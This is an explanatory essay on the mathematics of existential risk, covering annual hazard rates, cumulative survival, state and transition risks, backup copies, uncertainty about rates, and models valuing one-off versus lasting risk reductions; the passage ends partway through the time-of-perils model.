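# Whether existential risk can be held at a low, stable annual rate

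## What a low, stable annual rate means

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers usually express the risk of one as a probability per year or per century, and some ask whether people could lower that probability and keep it low. Even a small annual risk, if it stays constant, makes a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

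In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out; it survives but never reaches technological maturity; it reaches maturity in an irreparably bad form; or it reaches maturity in good order but later ruins its prospects. By technological maturity he means close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), more briefly describes existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and lists extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Both include whatever might descend from us. Bostrom counts all intelligent life that began on Earth, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord making room for successors to *Homo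 sapiens*.

Under these definitions, a plague that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a permanent world tyranny would be one even if it kept everyone alive. A government that prevented extinction by locking the world into a terrible condition would therefore have caused an existential catastrophe rather than lowered the rate.

The definitions also depend partly on values, so two people who agree on every fact could still estimate different annual rates. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while the two remaining classes depend on a judgement of what a good future is. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several rival definitions, including one based on lost potential and another based on lost expected value (the value of each possible future weighted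 by its probability). She suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that these two are equivalent once "potential" is properly understood. Extinction is the easiest class to count, and some well-known estimates cover only extinction.

### From one year to a thousand

The hazard rate, or annual rate, is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. The survival probability is the chance of getting through a whole period without one. The cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens during that period, so if the survival probability for a century is 90%, the cumulative risk is 10%.

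For the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), written for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern and his team had to decide how much weight to give benefits in the far future. They declined, on ethical grounds, to count people for less merely because they live later. But they did allow for the possibility that nobody will be alive to benefit, and for this they assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a figure nobody had measured.

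At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999. The second year takes away 0.1% of what is left, so the chance of surviving both years is 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.998001. Over a hundred years, the chance of survival falls to about 0.905, which leaves a cumulative risk of 9.5%, the figure Bostrom gives in converting Stern's assumption. Over a thousand years, it falls to about 0.905^10, or 0.37, and the cumulative risk is 63%.

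| Period at 0.1% a year | Summed hazard | Chance of survival | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 1% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 10% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 100% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 years | 1,000% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The second column adds up the yearly rates. The sum approximates the total risk well over a decade, but over a millennium it reaches 100%, even though more than a third of the possible histories still contain survivors. The sum is too high because it counts some histories twice. A catastrophe in year 600 can only happen in a world that survived the first 599 years.

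If the annual rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If the rate varies, the chance of surviving is the product of the yearly survival chances. The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into an annual rate. A cumulative risk of 1% per century, spread evenly, corresponds to an annual rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%.

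Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) treats time as continuous and uses the methods that actuaries and engineers apply to deaths and breakdowns. Sandberg defines the hazard as −*S*′(*t*)/*S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) is the chance of surviving beyond time *t*. This is the speed at which the survival curve is falling, divided by its current height. Because of that division, the hazard need not shrink as survival becomes less likely. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the chance as judged today that extinction happens in exactly the thousandth year is only about 0.04%, because the world will probably have ended earlier. For anyone alive at the start of that year, the risk is still 0.1%.

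Sandberg notes that under a constant hazard, the expected remaining lifetime never changes. At 0.1% a year it is about 1,000 years, so a civilisation that has already lasted 900 years can still expect about 1,000 more. Individual humans are different because their hazard climbs steeply with age.

"Low" also needs some care, because a reduction in risk can be relative or absolute. Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* distinguishes relative reductions, which remove a fraction of the existing risk, from absolute ones, which subtract a fixed amount. If the risk is 20%, a 10% relative reduction lowers it to 18%, while a 10% absolute reduction lowers it to 10%. The size of a reduction also depends on the period considered. Suppose a policy permanently halves Stern's rate to 0.05% a year. Cumulative risk over a century then falls by almost half, from 9.5%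 to 4.9%. Over a thousand years it falls from 63% to 39%, which is a smaller relative reduction but an absolute reduction about five times as large.

### State risk and transition risk

Very different histories can have the same average annual rate. A hundred years at 0.1% each carry the same cumulative risk as 99 perfectly safe years and one year at 9.5%. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* summarises the distinction.

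A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. The entry's example is an asteroid impact. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. The entry gives the introduction of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example. The length of a transition does not in general determine how dangerous it is.

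Sandberg plots survival on a logarithmic scale against time, so a constant state risk appears as a straight line sloping down. Lowering the state risk makes the slope gentler afterward. A transition risk appears as a vertical drop. If the transition does not change the later slope, and its risk does not depend on when it happens, then its timing does not affect the chance of surviving to any date after it. Sandberg concludes that people might want to postpone such a transition indefinitely, but that they should want a transition that lowers the state risk to happen early, provided that haste does not make it more dangerous.

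Whether and when a world introduces a risky technology can greatly change its chance of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state risk is 0.1% a year, and that a new technology carries a one-time 5% risk of catastrophe but afterwards cuts the state risk to 0.01%. A world that introduces it at once has an 86% chance of surviving a thousand years. The chance is 55% if it waits 500 years and 37% if it never introduces the technology. But if twenty years of preparation would cut the one-time risk from 5% to 1%, waiting those twenty years would raise the chance to about 88%. If the preparation took fifty years, the chance would be 85.6%, slightly below the 86.0% for acting at once, because the extra years at the old rate would add slightly more risk than the preparation removed.

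The EA Forum entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. The link is loose, because people also create state risks. The danger from large nuclear arsenals, for example, lasts as long as countries keep them ready for use. A transition can also leave a new state risk behind. Bostrom imagines a discovery that gives immense destructive power to a great many individuals, with no defence against it and no way to keep it from them. In a large enough population somebody would eventually use it, however smoothly the discovery went. He thinks the atomic bomb could have been like this if it had not required fissile material that is rare and expensive to make.

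### Existential security

Ord uses the term "existential security" for "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Getting there involves two tasks. Humanity must get out of immediate danger, which he calls preserving its potential, and it must also protect that potential by building lasting safeguards. He compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. The safeguards would include major changes to norms and institutions. Ord does not think this work requires anyone to foresee every future danger. It would be enough for humanity to take new risks seriously from their onset, and to manage or avoid them.

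Ord thinks humanity can accept only so much risk over its entire future, and that each generation uses up part of this budget. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible to reach and which might do harm to pursue.

Bostrom is warier of trying to stay at a safe level, and argues that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, even if parts of it are less sustainable than the present. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but in flight it will soon run out of fuel. The crew could burn less fuel and hover, but that would only delay the crash. They would do better to burn it faster and escape Earth's gravity. If Bostrom is right, a low annual rate this decade is a poor measure of success when it comes from measures that only delay a catastrophe. The analogy does not establish that a lasting safe state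 exists, though, and Bostrom himself says that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

Discussions of existential security often run three questions together:

- Can people bring the annual rate down to a low level?
- Can they keep it there, through changes of government, technology and public interest?
- If they did, would a constant low rate be enough?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Countries might reach a low rate by dismantling their most dangerous weapons, then lose it by rebuilding them a generation later. A rate can also be stable but far too high.

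Whether a constant rate is enough depends on how long a future we consider. At one in a million a year, cumulative risk is 0.1% over a thousand years, which most people would call safe, but 63% over a million years. Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, supposes that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Over that span, the same rate makes catastrophe almost certain. This is why Ord wants the rate to keep falling from century to century.

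### A feature of the world or a degree of belief

"The annual rate" can refer to two things. The first is how prone the world is to catastrophe, given its present weapons, laboratories, governments and passing asteroids, regardless of what anyone believes. The second is how confident a reasonable person should be, on the available evidence, that a catastrophe will happen.

Both Ord and Bostrom use probability in the second sense. Ord does so because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can count how often it occurs in the long run. Bostrom gives the example of a cave with no lion in it. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, the cave is still unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision.

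The actual danger and the reasonable degree of belief in it can change independently. When astronomers track an asteroid and work out that it will miss Earth, the reasonable degree of belief in an impact falls, but the asteroid's orbit hasn't changed. If a laboratory secretly develops a more dangerous virus, the world becomes less safe while everyone else's estimate stays the same. A falling estimate is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anyone has made the world safer. Bostrom notes that probability in his sense applies to a particular date, because it changes as new information arrives.

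Errors in the analysis itself make very low rates hard to establish. Bostrom discusses an argument by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg about scientific assessments that find a disaster extremely unlikely. Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand that their calculation contains a serious mistake, and that, if it does, the true risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million. A careful person should therefore assign an overall risk about a thousand times the calculated figure, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. Making the hazard itself smaller would barely change that number. To lower it, the physicists would have to check their reasoning or find independent evidence that does not share its flaws.

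## How constant, falling and uncertain rates add up over time

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays constant at any rate above zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 over time. The chance of surviving *n* years at an annual rate *r* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks by the same proportion every year and approaches zero.

At a constant annual risk *r*, the expected length of survival, *L*, is 1/*r* years, counting the year of the catastrophe. The first year always counts. With probability 1 − *r* the world reaches the next year, and because the risk is unchanged, the expected survival from then on is again *L*. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *r*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*r*. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 693 years, but the small chance of surviving much longer raises the average to 1,000 years.

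Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the same reasoning to anything that can be destroyed only once, from tax records on a hard drive to a civilisation. He concludes that something has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly chance of survival rises towards 100% fast enough.

### When the summed hazard is finite

If the hazard rates in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…. As long as no year is certain to be fatal, this chance is above zero exactly when the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite.

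The chance of survival is the product of the annual survival probabilities, 1 − *h*, where *h* is each year's risk, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the terms −ln(1 − *h*). Each term is at least *h*, and at most 2*h* when *h* is below one half. The sum of these terms is therefore finite exactly when the sum of the annual rates is finite. When the rates are small, the two sums are nearly equal, so the chance of survival is close to e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the rates.

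That formula is exact in continuous time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models risk during the development of advanced AI, starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a summed hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. State risk makes up half of that hazard. Removing all of the state risk and leaving the rest unchanged would reduce the summed hazard to ln 2 and double the chance of survival from 25% to 50%.

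Even if the annual risk falls towards zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely can still be zero if the risk falls too slowly. If the hazard is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to 1/(*n* + 1). That is 0.1% after 999 years, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If each hazard is squared, giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival is 50.05% after 999 years and never drops below 50%. The summed hazard is infinite when the rate falls like 1/*t* but finite when it falls like 1/*t*².

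In the slower series, catastrophe is certain, yet the expected length of survival is infinite because the chances of surviving to each year (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) have an infinite sum. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a declining hazard can make the expected future infinite even for someone who is sure that the future is finite. An infinite expected future is therefore not evidence of any chance of lasting forever.

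Eubanks shows that a world can have a chance of surviving forever if its annual risk falls only slightly faster than 1/*t*, though that chance may be poor. In these examples, the world has a 99% chance of surviving its first year. If its risk then falls like 1/*t*², it has a 98% chance of surviving forever. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the chance is 90%, and with 1.01 it is 36%.

In Ord's example in *The Precipice*, risk falls much faster than in any of these. He supposes that the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on). These risks add up to 1% divided by 0.1, or 10%, and multiplying the survival chances together gives about a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ten centuries at a constant 1% would carry almost exactly the same total risk as this endless future. Ord notes that if the risk stayed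 at 1% per century, humanity could expect to last another 100 centuries, only 5% of the time it has already survived.

The schedule is demanding, though. By the hundredth century, the risk must be down to about three in ten million per century and still falling by a tenth each century. If it instead stopped falling at one in a million per century, a level it would reach after about 9,000 years, that remaining risk alone would add up to a summed hazard of about 10 over a billion years (ten million centuries). The chance of survival would be about 0.0045%.

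The rate need not fall every year for the sum to be finite. A bad decade, or even a bad millennium, lowers the chance of survival but can't by itself make the sum infinite. Transition risks also count towards the sum. If a new technology arrived every thousand years, forever, and each one brought a 1% chance of catastrophe, catastrophe would be certain even if all the years between were perfectly safe.

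### A long but limited future

Surviving forever may be the wrong standard. If something such as the death of the last stars will end humanity's future anyway, a small enough constant rate gives humanity a good chance of lasting until then. The summed hazard is the rate multiplied by the number of years left. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1%, and the rate never has to fall further. Over a billion years, a rate of one in 100 billion a year gives the same total.

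The annual rate can stay constant if it is low in proportion to the time it must cover. Nobody could confirm rates this low by waiting. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on the design of space settlements, discusses this problem on a far smaller scale. A settlement with a 99% chance of lasting a century needs a catastrophe rate of about one in 10,000 a year. A prototype with that rate has a 99.9% chance of surviving ten years, but one that is a hundred times more dangerous still has a 90% chance, so a safe decade is weak evidence of which rate a prototype has. Engineers have to argue for a settlement's safety from what they know about how each part fails and what the parts share.

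### Independent copies and shared dangers

One way to keep lowering the rate is to add backup copies. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) assume that each copy has the same chance μ of being destroyed in each period, independently of the others, and that the survivors quickly replace any lost copy. The chance of losing all *N* copies in the same period is then μᴺ. If the number of copies is fixed, this is a smaller but still constant rate, so total loss remains certain eventually. To avoid this, the number of copies has to grow, but it can grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

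Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of destruction per period, and the owner keeps 2 log₁₀ *t* copies in period *t*. The owner then needs two copies in period 10, four in period 100, six in period 1,000 and only twelve in period one million. The chance of losing all of them in period *t* is 0.1^(2 log₁₀ *t*) = 1/*t*², which falls fast enough that an owner who starts in period 10 and rounds fractions up has at least a 90% chance of never losing every copy. With half as many copies, the chance of losing all of them in period *t* would be 1/*t*, and the owner would be certain to lose every copy eventually.

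The general proof has the same form. If *N* is the logarithm of *t* to some base *a*, the joint risk is *t* raised to the power log_*a*(μ). When *a* is between 1 and 1/μ, that power is below −1, so the sum is finite. With a larger base, *N* grows too slowly for the sum to be finite.

Eubanks considers a more generous scheme, in which a data owner adds one hard drive every year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, the data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Copies also help when the risk to each one is falling. A single copy whose risk falls like 1/*t* is certain to be lost eventually, but the joint risk to two independent copies falls like 1/*t*², so the data have some chance of lasting forever.

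A growing population can also make the risk fall over time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, by Sandberg, models a population that grows exponentially while random disasters kill part of it. In some runs the population dies out early. In others it outgrows the disasters, and the risk falls exponentially, which is more than fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely. This result may not hold if disasters grow along with the population.

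All these results depend heavily on the copies failing independently. Some correlation is tolerable. If half the copies always survive or fail together, Sandberg and Armstrong's formula requires roughly twice as many. If large collections attract attackers, the number of copies might have to grow as the square of a logarithm, which is still slow. But adding copies cannot reduce the total risk below the common-mode risk, which is the risk of losing every copy at once.

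If each period in the earlier example also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a shared event that destroys everything, the total risk with six copies is about two in a million per period. Half of that is the chance that all six copies fail separately in the same period. Twelve copies cut the total to about one in a million, and adding more barely reduces it further. If the chance of the shared event stays constant, total loss is again certain in the long run.

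Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, which threaten all copies at once, to dominate in practice. Some come from the copying system, which might fail to detect the loss of a copy. Several independent systems for managing copies could address that. External dangers are harder to address, and in the very distant future matter may no longer be stable enough to store anything. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes a similar problem with a settlement's backup equipment. Two independent units protect the settlement if crews can repair one before the other fails, but shared power, cooling, software or staff could bring both down together.

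For humanity the copies would be self-sufficient settlements. The theorem helps only against dangers that strike them separately, such as an asteroid hitting one planet, and not against those that might spread to all of them, such as a permanent tyranny. Eubanks adds that copying works only where the survival of a copy counts as survival, which is not true of an original oil painting. A civilisation without copies has to rely on foresight, and in his model it must keep getting better at predicting threats, because a single fatal threat it failed to predict would end it.

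### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far have assumed that the rate is known. In practice people are unsure what it is, and this uncertainty changes the arithmetic even if the true rate is constant.

Suppose someone gives half their credence to a constant rate of 1% a year and half to a constant rate of 0.01%. The expected rate for the first year is the average, 0.505%. Imagine 2,000 possible worlds, 1,000 of each kind. After a century, about 366 of the dangerous worlds and 990 of the safer ones still have survivors. Someone in one of these 1,356 worlds, with no other evidence, should give 27% credence to being in a dangerous one. The expected rate for the next year is then 0.277%, a little over half the first-year rate.

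| Years survived | Credence in the 1% rate | Expected rate for the next year | Chance, judged today, of surviving this long | The same chance if the rate were known to be 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.277% | 67.8% | 60.3% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.017% | 47.9% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.010% | 45.2% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.010% | 18.4% | practically 0 |

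This fall is only in people's estimate of the risk. In each of the 2,000 worlds, the actual danger is the same in year 500 as in year 1. If the true rate is 1%, a society that has survived 500 years by luck, and reasonably believes its annual risk is now 0.017%, still faces a 1% chance of catastrophe in the following year.

The expected rate can fall even while the true rate rises. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *On mixture failure rates ordering*, find that a mixed group's failure rate can decrease although the rate for every component is rising. If both possible rates in the example rose by a tenth over the first century, the expected rate would still fall from 0.505% to about 0.29%.

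The same pattern lies behind the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to have a long time left. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this effect also arises from constant or increasing hazards when their size is uncertain, although people often suppose that it requires a declining hazard. Ord calls this an epistemic Lindy effect when only our estimates change. For example, the longer an atom of an unidentified radioactive isotope goes without decaying, the more stable we should think it is, though nothing about the atom has changed.

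How quickly the expected rate falls depends on how credence is spread across the possible rates. If someone considers every risk per century from 0% to 100% equally likely, the expected risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, then 1/4, and so on. This matches the borderline series above, so eventual catastrophe has probability one, but the expected survival time is infinite.

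A less extreme spread of credence over the possible rates gives a similar curve. If credence follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits this formula to Sozou (1998), whose *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* sought to explain why people in experiments discount delayed rewards as if the danger of losing them fell with time. With a mean rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 9%, compared with 0.005% if the rate were known to be 0.1%.

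### Weitzman's argument and the fixed floor

Economists use the same mathematics to value money in the far future. A discount rate compounds to shrink the present value of a future sum, just as a hazard rate compounds to shrink the chance of survival. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when nobody knows the right discount rate, one should average the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar) rather than the rates.

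At a discount rate of 1% a year, $1,000 due in 200 years is worth about $137 today. At 7% it is worth about a tenth of a cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average present value is about $68, which corresponds to an effective rate of 1.35%. Averaging the rates first would instead give 4% and a present value of 39 cents. As the delay grows, the 7% case contributes less and less to the average, and the effective rate approaches 1%. Weitzman proved the general result that, in the limit, only the lowest possible rate matters. The UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline over time, an approach that *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2014) traces to Weitzman.

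If there are two possible annual rates of risk, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each rate, weighted by our credence in that rate. Economists have argued over whether averaging present values is the right way to value future money, but this calculation doesn't depend on that dispute.

Some models of existential risk have it fall after a dangerous period to a floor of one in 10,000 a year and then stay there for good. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million. Critics object that such a model all but rules out long survival by assumption, and that nobody has grounds for being that sure of the floor. Giving even 1% credence to a floor of one in 100 million a year raises the chance of lasting a million years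 to about 1%.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly objects to extending Stern's 0.1% a year over many millennia. At that rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The post's author cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%.

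The objection is strong when the uncertainty is about a lasting condition, but it has no force when the rate merely fluctuates. Suppose a fair coin toss set each year's risk at either 1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving each year would be 99.495%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.6%. If a single toss set the rate permanently, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 45%. A constant average rate is therefore a fair summary of independent yearly fluctuations, but a very poor one of a world that might be lastingly safe or lastingly dangerous.

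The chance of long-term survival therefore depends heavily on how much credence the low rates deserve, which the arithmetic cannot determine. Lowering the credence in the table's 0.01% rate from 50% to 10% would reduce the chance of lasting 10,000 years to under 4%. The chance of surviving forever would be zero at either credence, because both rates are constant and above zero. It becomes positive only if some credence goes to futures in which the summed hazard is finite. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a credence of 5% or 10% would be reasonable for the possibility that something secures humanity's long-term survival, and describes the figure as a subjective judgement.

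## One-off and lasting risk reductions compared

A one-off reduction lowers existential risk for a limited period, after which the old rate returns, while a lasting reduction keeps the rate lower. Lasting reductions are worth more, but how much more depends on the risk that remains, because a safeguard that could last a thousand years provides no further benefit if civilisation dies out after two hundred.

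### The Ord-Adamczewski model

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model for valuing both kinds of reduction. The philosopher David Thorstad used it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023). In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk, *r*. Every catastrophe is assumed to cause extinction, so nothing of value comes after one.

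A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes (1 − *r*)*v* to the expected value of the future, the next contributes (1 − *r*)²*v*, and the series adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth 4*v* if the risk is 20% a century, the figure Thorstad uses for a pessimistic view, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in each later century at *r*. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it yields this century's value, *v*, plus the expected value of all later centuries, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

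The value of a given percentage cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but its survivors can expect a less valuable future, and the two effects cancel. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of one century, and eliminating it for *N* centuries would be worth *Nv*.

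High risk looks like an even weaker reason to act when the cut is measured in percentage points. Taking 0.1 percentage points off this century's risk is worth 0.005*v* if the risk is 20% a century, but 0.5*v* if it is 0.2%.

A permanent cut of a fraction *f* lowers the risk to (1 − *f*)*r* in every century. This raises the value of the future from *v*(1/*r* − 1) to *v*(1/((1 − *f*)*r*) − 1), a gain of *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for the same cut made once. A permanent 90% cut, which leaves a risk of 2% a century, is worth 45*v*.

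Dividing the permanent value by the one-off value gives 1/((1 − *f*)*r*), which is the number of centuries humanity can expect to last at the reduced rate. Permanence therefore matters most in a world that is already fairly safe. If the risk starts at 0.2% a century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 56*v*, while a one-off 10% cut is still worth 0.1*v*.

These figures would be larger if later centuries were better or more populous than this one. *High risk, low reward* includes calculations for a future whose value grows each century. At a risk of 20% a century, a one-off 10% cut is worth 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to time, 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. At 0.2% a century, the three figures are 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and about 75 million *v*. Growth adds far more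 to the value of a cut when the risk is low, because people are then more likely to survive to see the growth.

### Reductions that decay

Most real safeguards last for some time but not forever. Suppose an institution halves Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, a cut of 0.05 percentage points, for as long as the institution exists. If it has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average and lowers the summed hazard by an average of 0.0005 × 100, or 0.05. If the chance is 0.1% a year, these averages rise to 1,000 years and 0.5.

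The smaller reduction is about as good as removing a single 5% risk. It raises the chance of surviving to any distant date by about 5% in relative terms. The larger reduction raises that chance by about 65% if it fades smoothly. If the institution instead works at full strength until it suddenly ends, the chance roughly doubles, because survival becomes much more likely in the few histories where the institution lasts several thousand years.

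The table's last column shows how many years each version of the cut would add to the 1,000 that humanity can expect at Stern's rate.

| How long the rate stays halved | Average cut in summed hazard | Extra years of expected survival |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Until an institution ends, at 1% a year | 0.05 | about 48 |
| Until an institution ends, at 0.1% a year | 0.5 | about 333 |
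| Forever | unlimited | 1,000 |

Making the institution ten times as durable multiplies the extra years by seven, and making it permanent only triples that larger number. Much of the additional protection falls in centuries that humanity would probably never reach.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán builds a more flexible version of the model. It works in years and allows any sequence of yearly risks and values. An action removes a fraction of the risk for a set number of years, which he calls its persistence. A law that the next government repeals might have a persistence of five years, while a space shield against asteroids might last for thousands.

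In one worked example, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.2229% for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

Muñoz Morán then runs 20 scenarios, which combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of value, for risk reductions that last from one year to 2,000 years. In each, the action removes 0.01% of the existing risk, which he considers more realistic than removing half. The results below are for two of the risk patterns, assume that every year has the same value, and are measured in years of a world like today's.

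| Persistence | Constant risk | High risk followed by low risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 0.0018 |
| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 |

The top figure under constant risk is *fv* with a year in place of a century. Making the reduction last 50 years instead of one multiplies its value almost fiftyfold in both columns. Making it last 2,000 years instead of 50, a fortyfold increase, multiplies its value by only about nine under constant risk and by three and a half when the risk falls anyway. The constant-risk figures fit a rate of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, humanity has little more than a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years, and even a permanent cut would be worth only 0.045.

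A long-lasting risk reduction is worth more if another dangerous period lies ahead. One of the scenarios has two dangerous periods with a safer one between them. Compared with the scenario that has a single dangerous period, a reduction lasting 50 years is worth less there, but one lasting 2,000 years is worth about a fifth more, presumably because it is still in effect when the second period arrives.

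How value changes over time matters even more than how long a risk reduction lasts. With persistence held fixed, the best and worst scenarios differ by about eight orders of magnitude, and the highest values come from futures in which value grows with the cube of time. Any single figure for the value of reducing risk therefore depends heavily on an assumption about growth.

Muñoz Morán suspects that risk reductions rarely persist for more than 50 years. He argues that political and technological change weakens most measures, and that few actions cut risk both deeply and for a long time. He also points out that someone else might have taken the same action a little later. If an action works for ten years, but another group would have taken it in year five, it is unclear how much of its persistence the first group should claim. He presents the 50-year limit as a hypothesis and offers no data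 for it. Testing it would require records of how long institutions and agreements last.

### Why a safe transition has a lasting result

A single effort to reduce a transition risk can have a permanent result. If careful preparation lowers a new technology's one-time risk from 5% to 1%, as in the earlier example, it raises the chance of surviving to any later date by about 4%. Nobody has to keep up the preparation, because the danger doesn't come back. Preventing a nuclear war this year also helps everyone who lives later, but the same arsenals will still pose a risk next year.

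The value of the preparation still depends on the level of risk afterwards. If the world then faces a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*, and the four percentage points are worth 0.16*v*. At 0.1% a century, they are worth 40*v*.

Assuming a constant rate can therefore mislead when some of today's risk comes from transitions. If 15 of this century's 20 percentage points of risk come from a transition and the other five from dangers that recur every century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 0.4*v*, four times its value if all 20 points recur. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this objection to Thorstad, with superintelligent AI as the example. The post adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. Following the economist Talbot Page, its author argues that such a hypothesis gets only one trial, because it is either true or false and this is not decided anew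 each year.

### A dangerous period followed by safety

The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad, who attributes the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, models it by supposing that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. A future that begins after the drop is worth *V* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

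Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed *fv*. The rest is the value gained after them. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Humanity then has a (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and if it does, the future after them is worth *V*.

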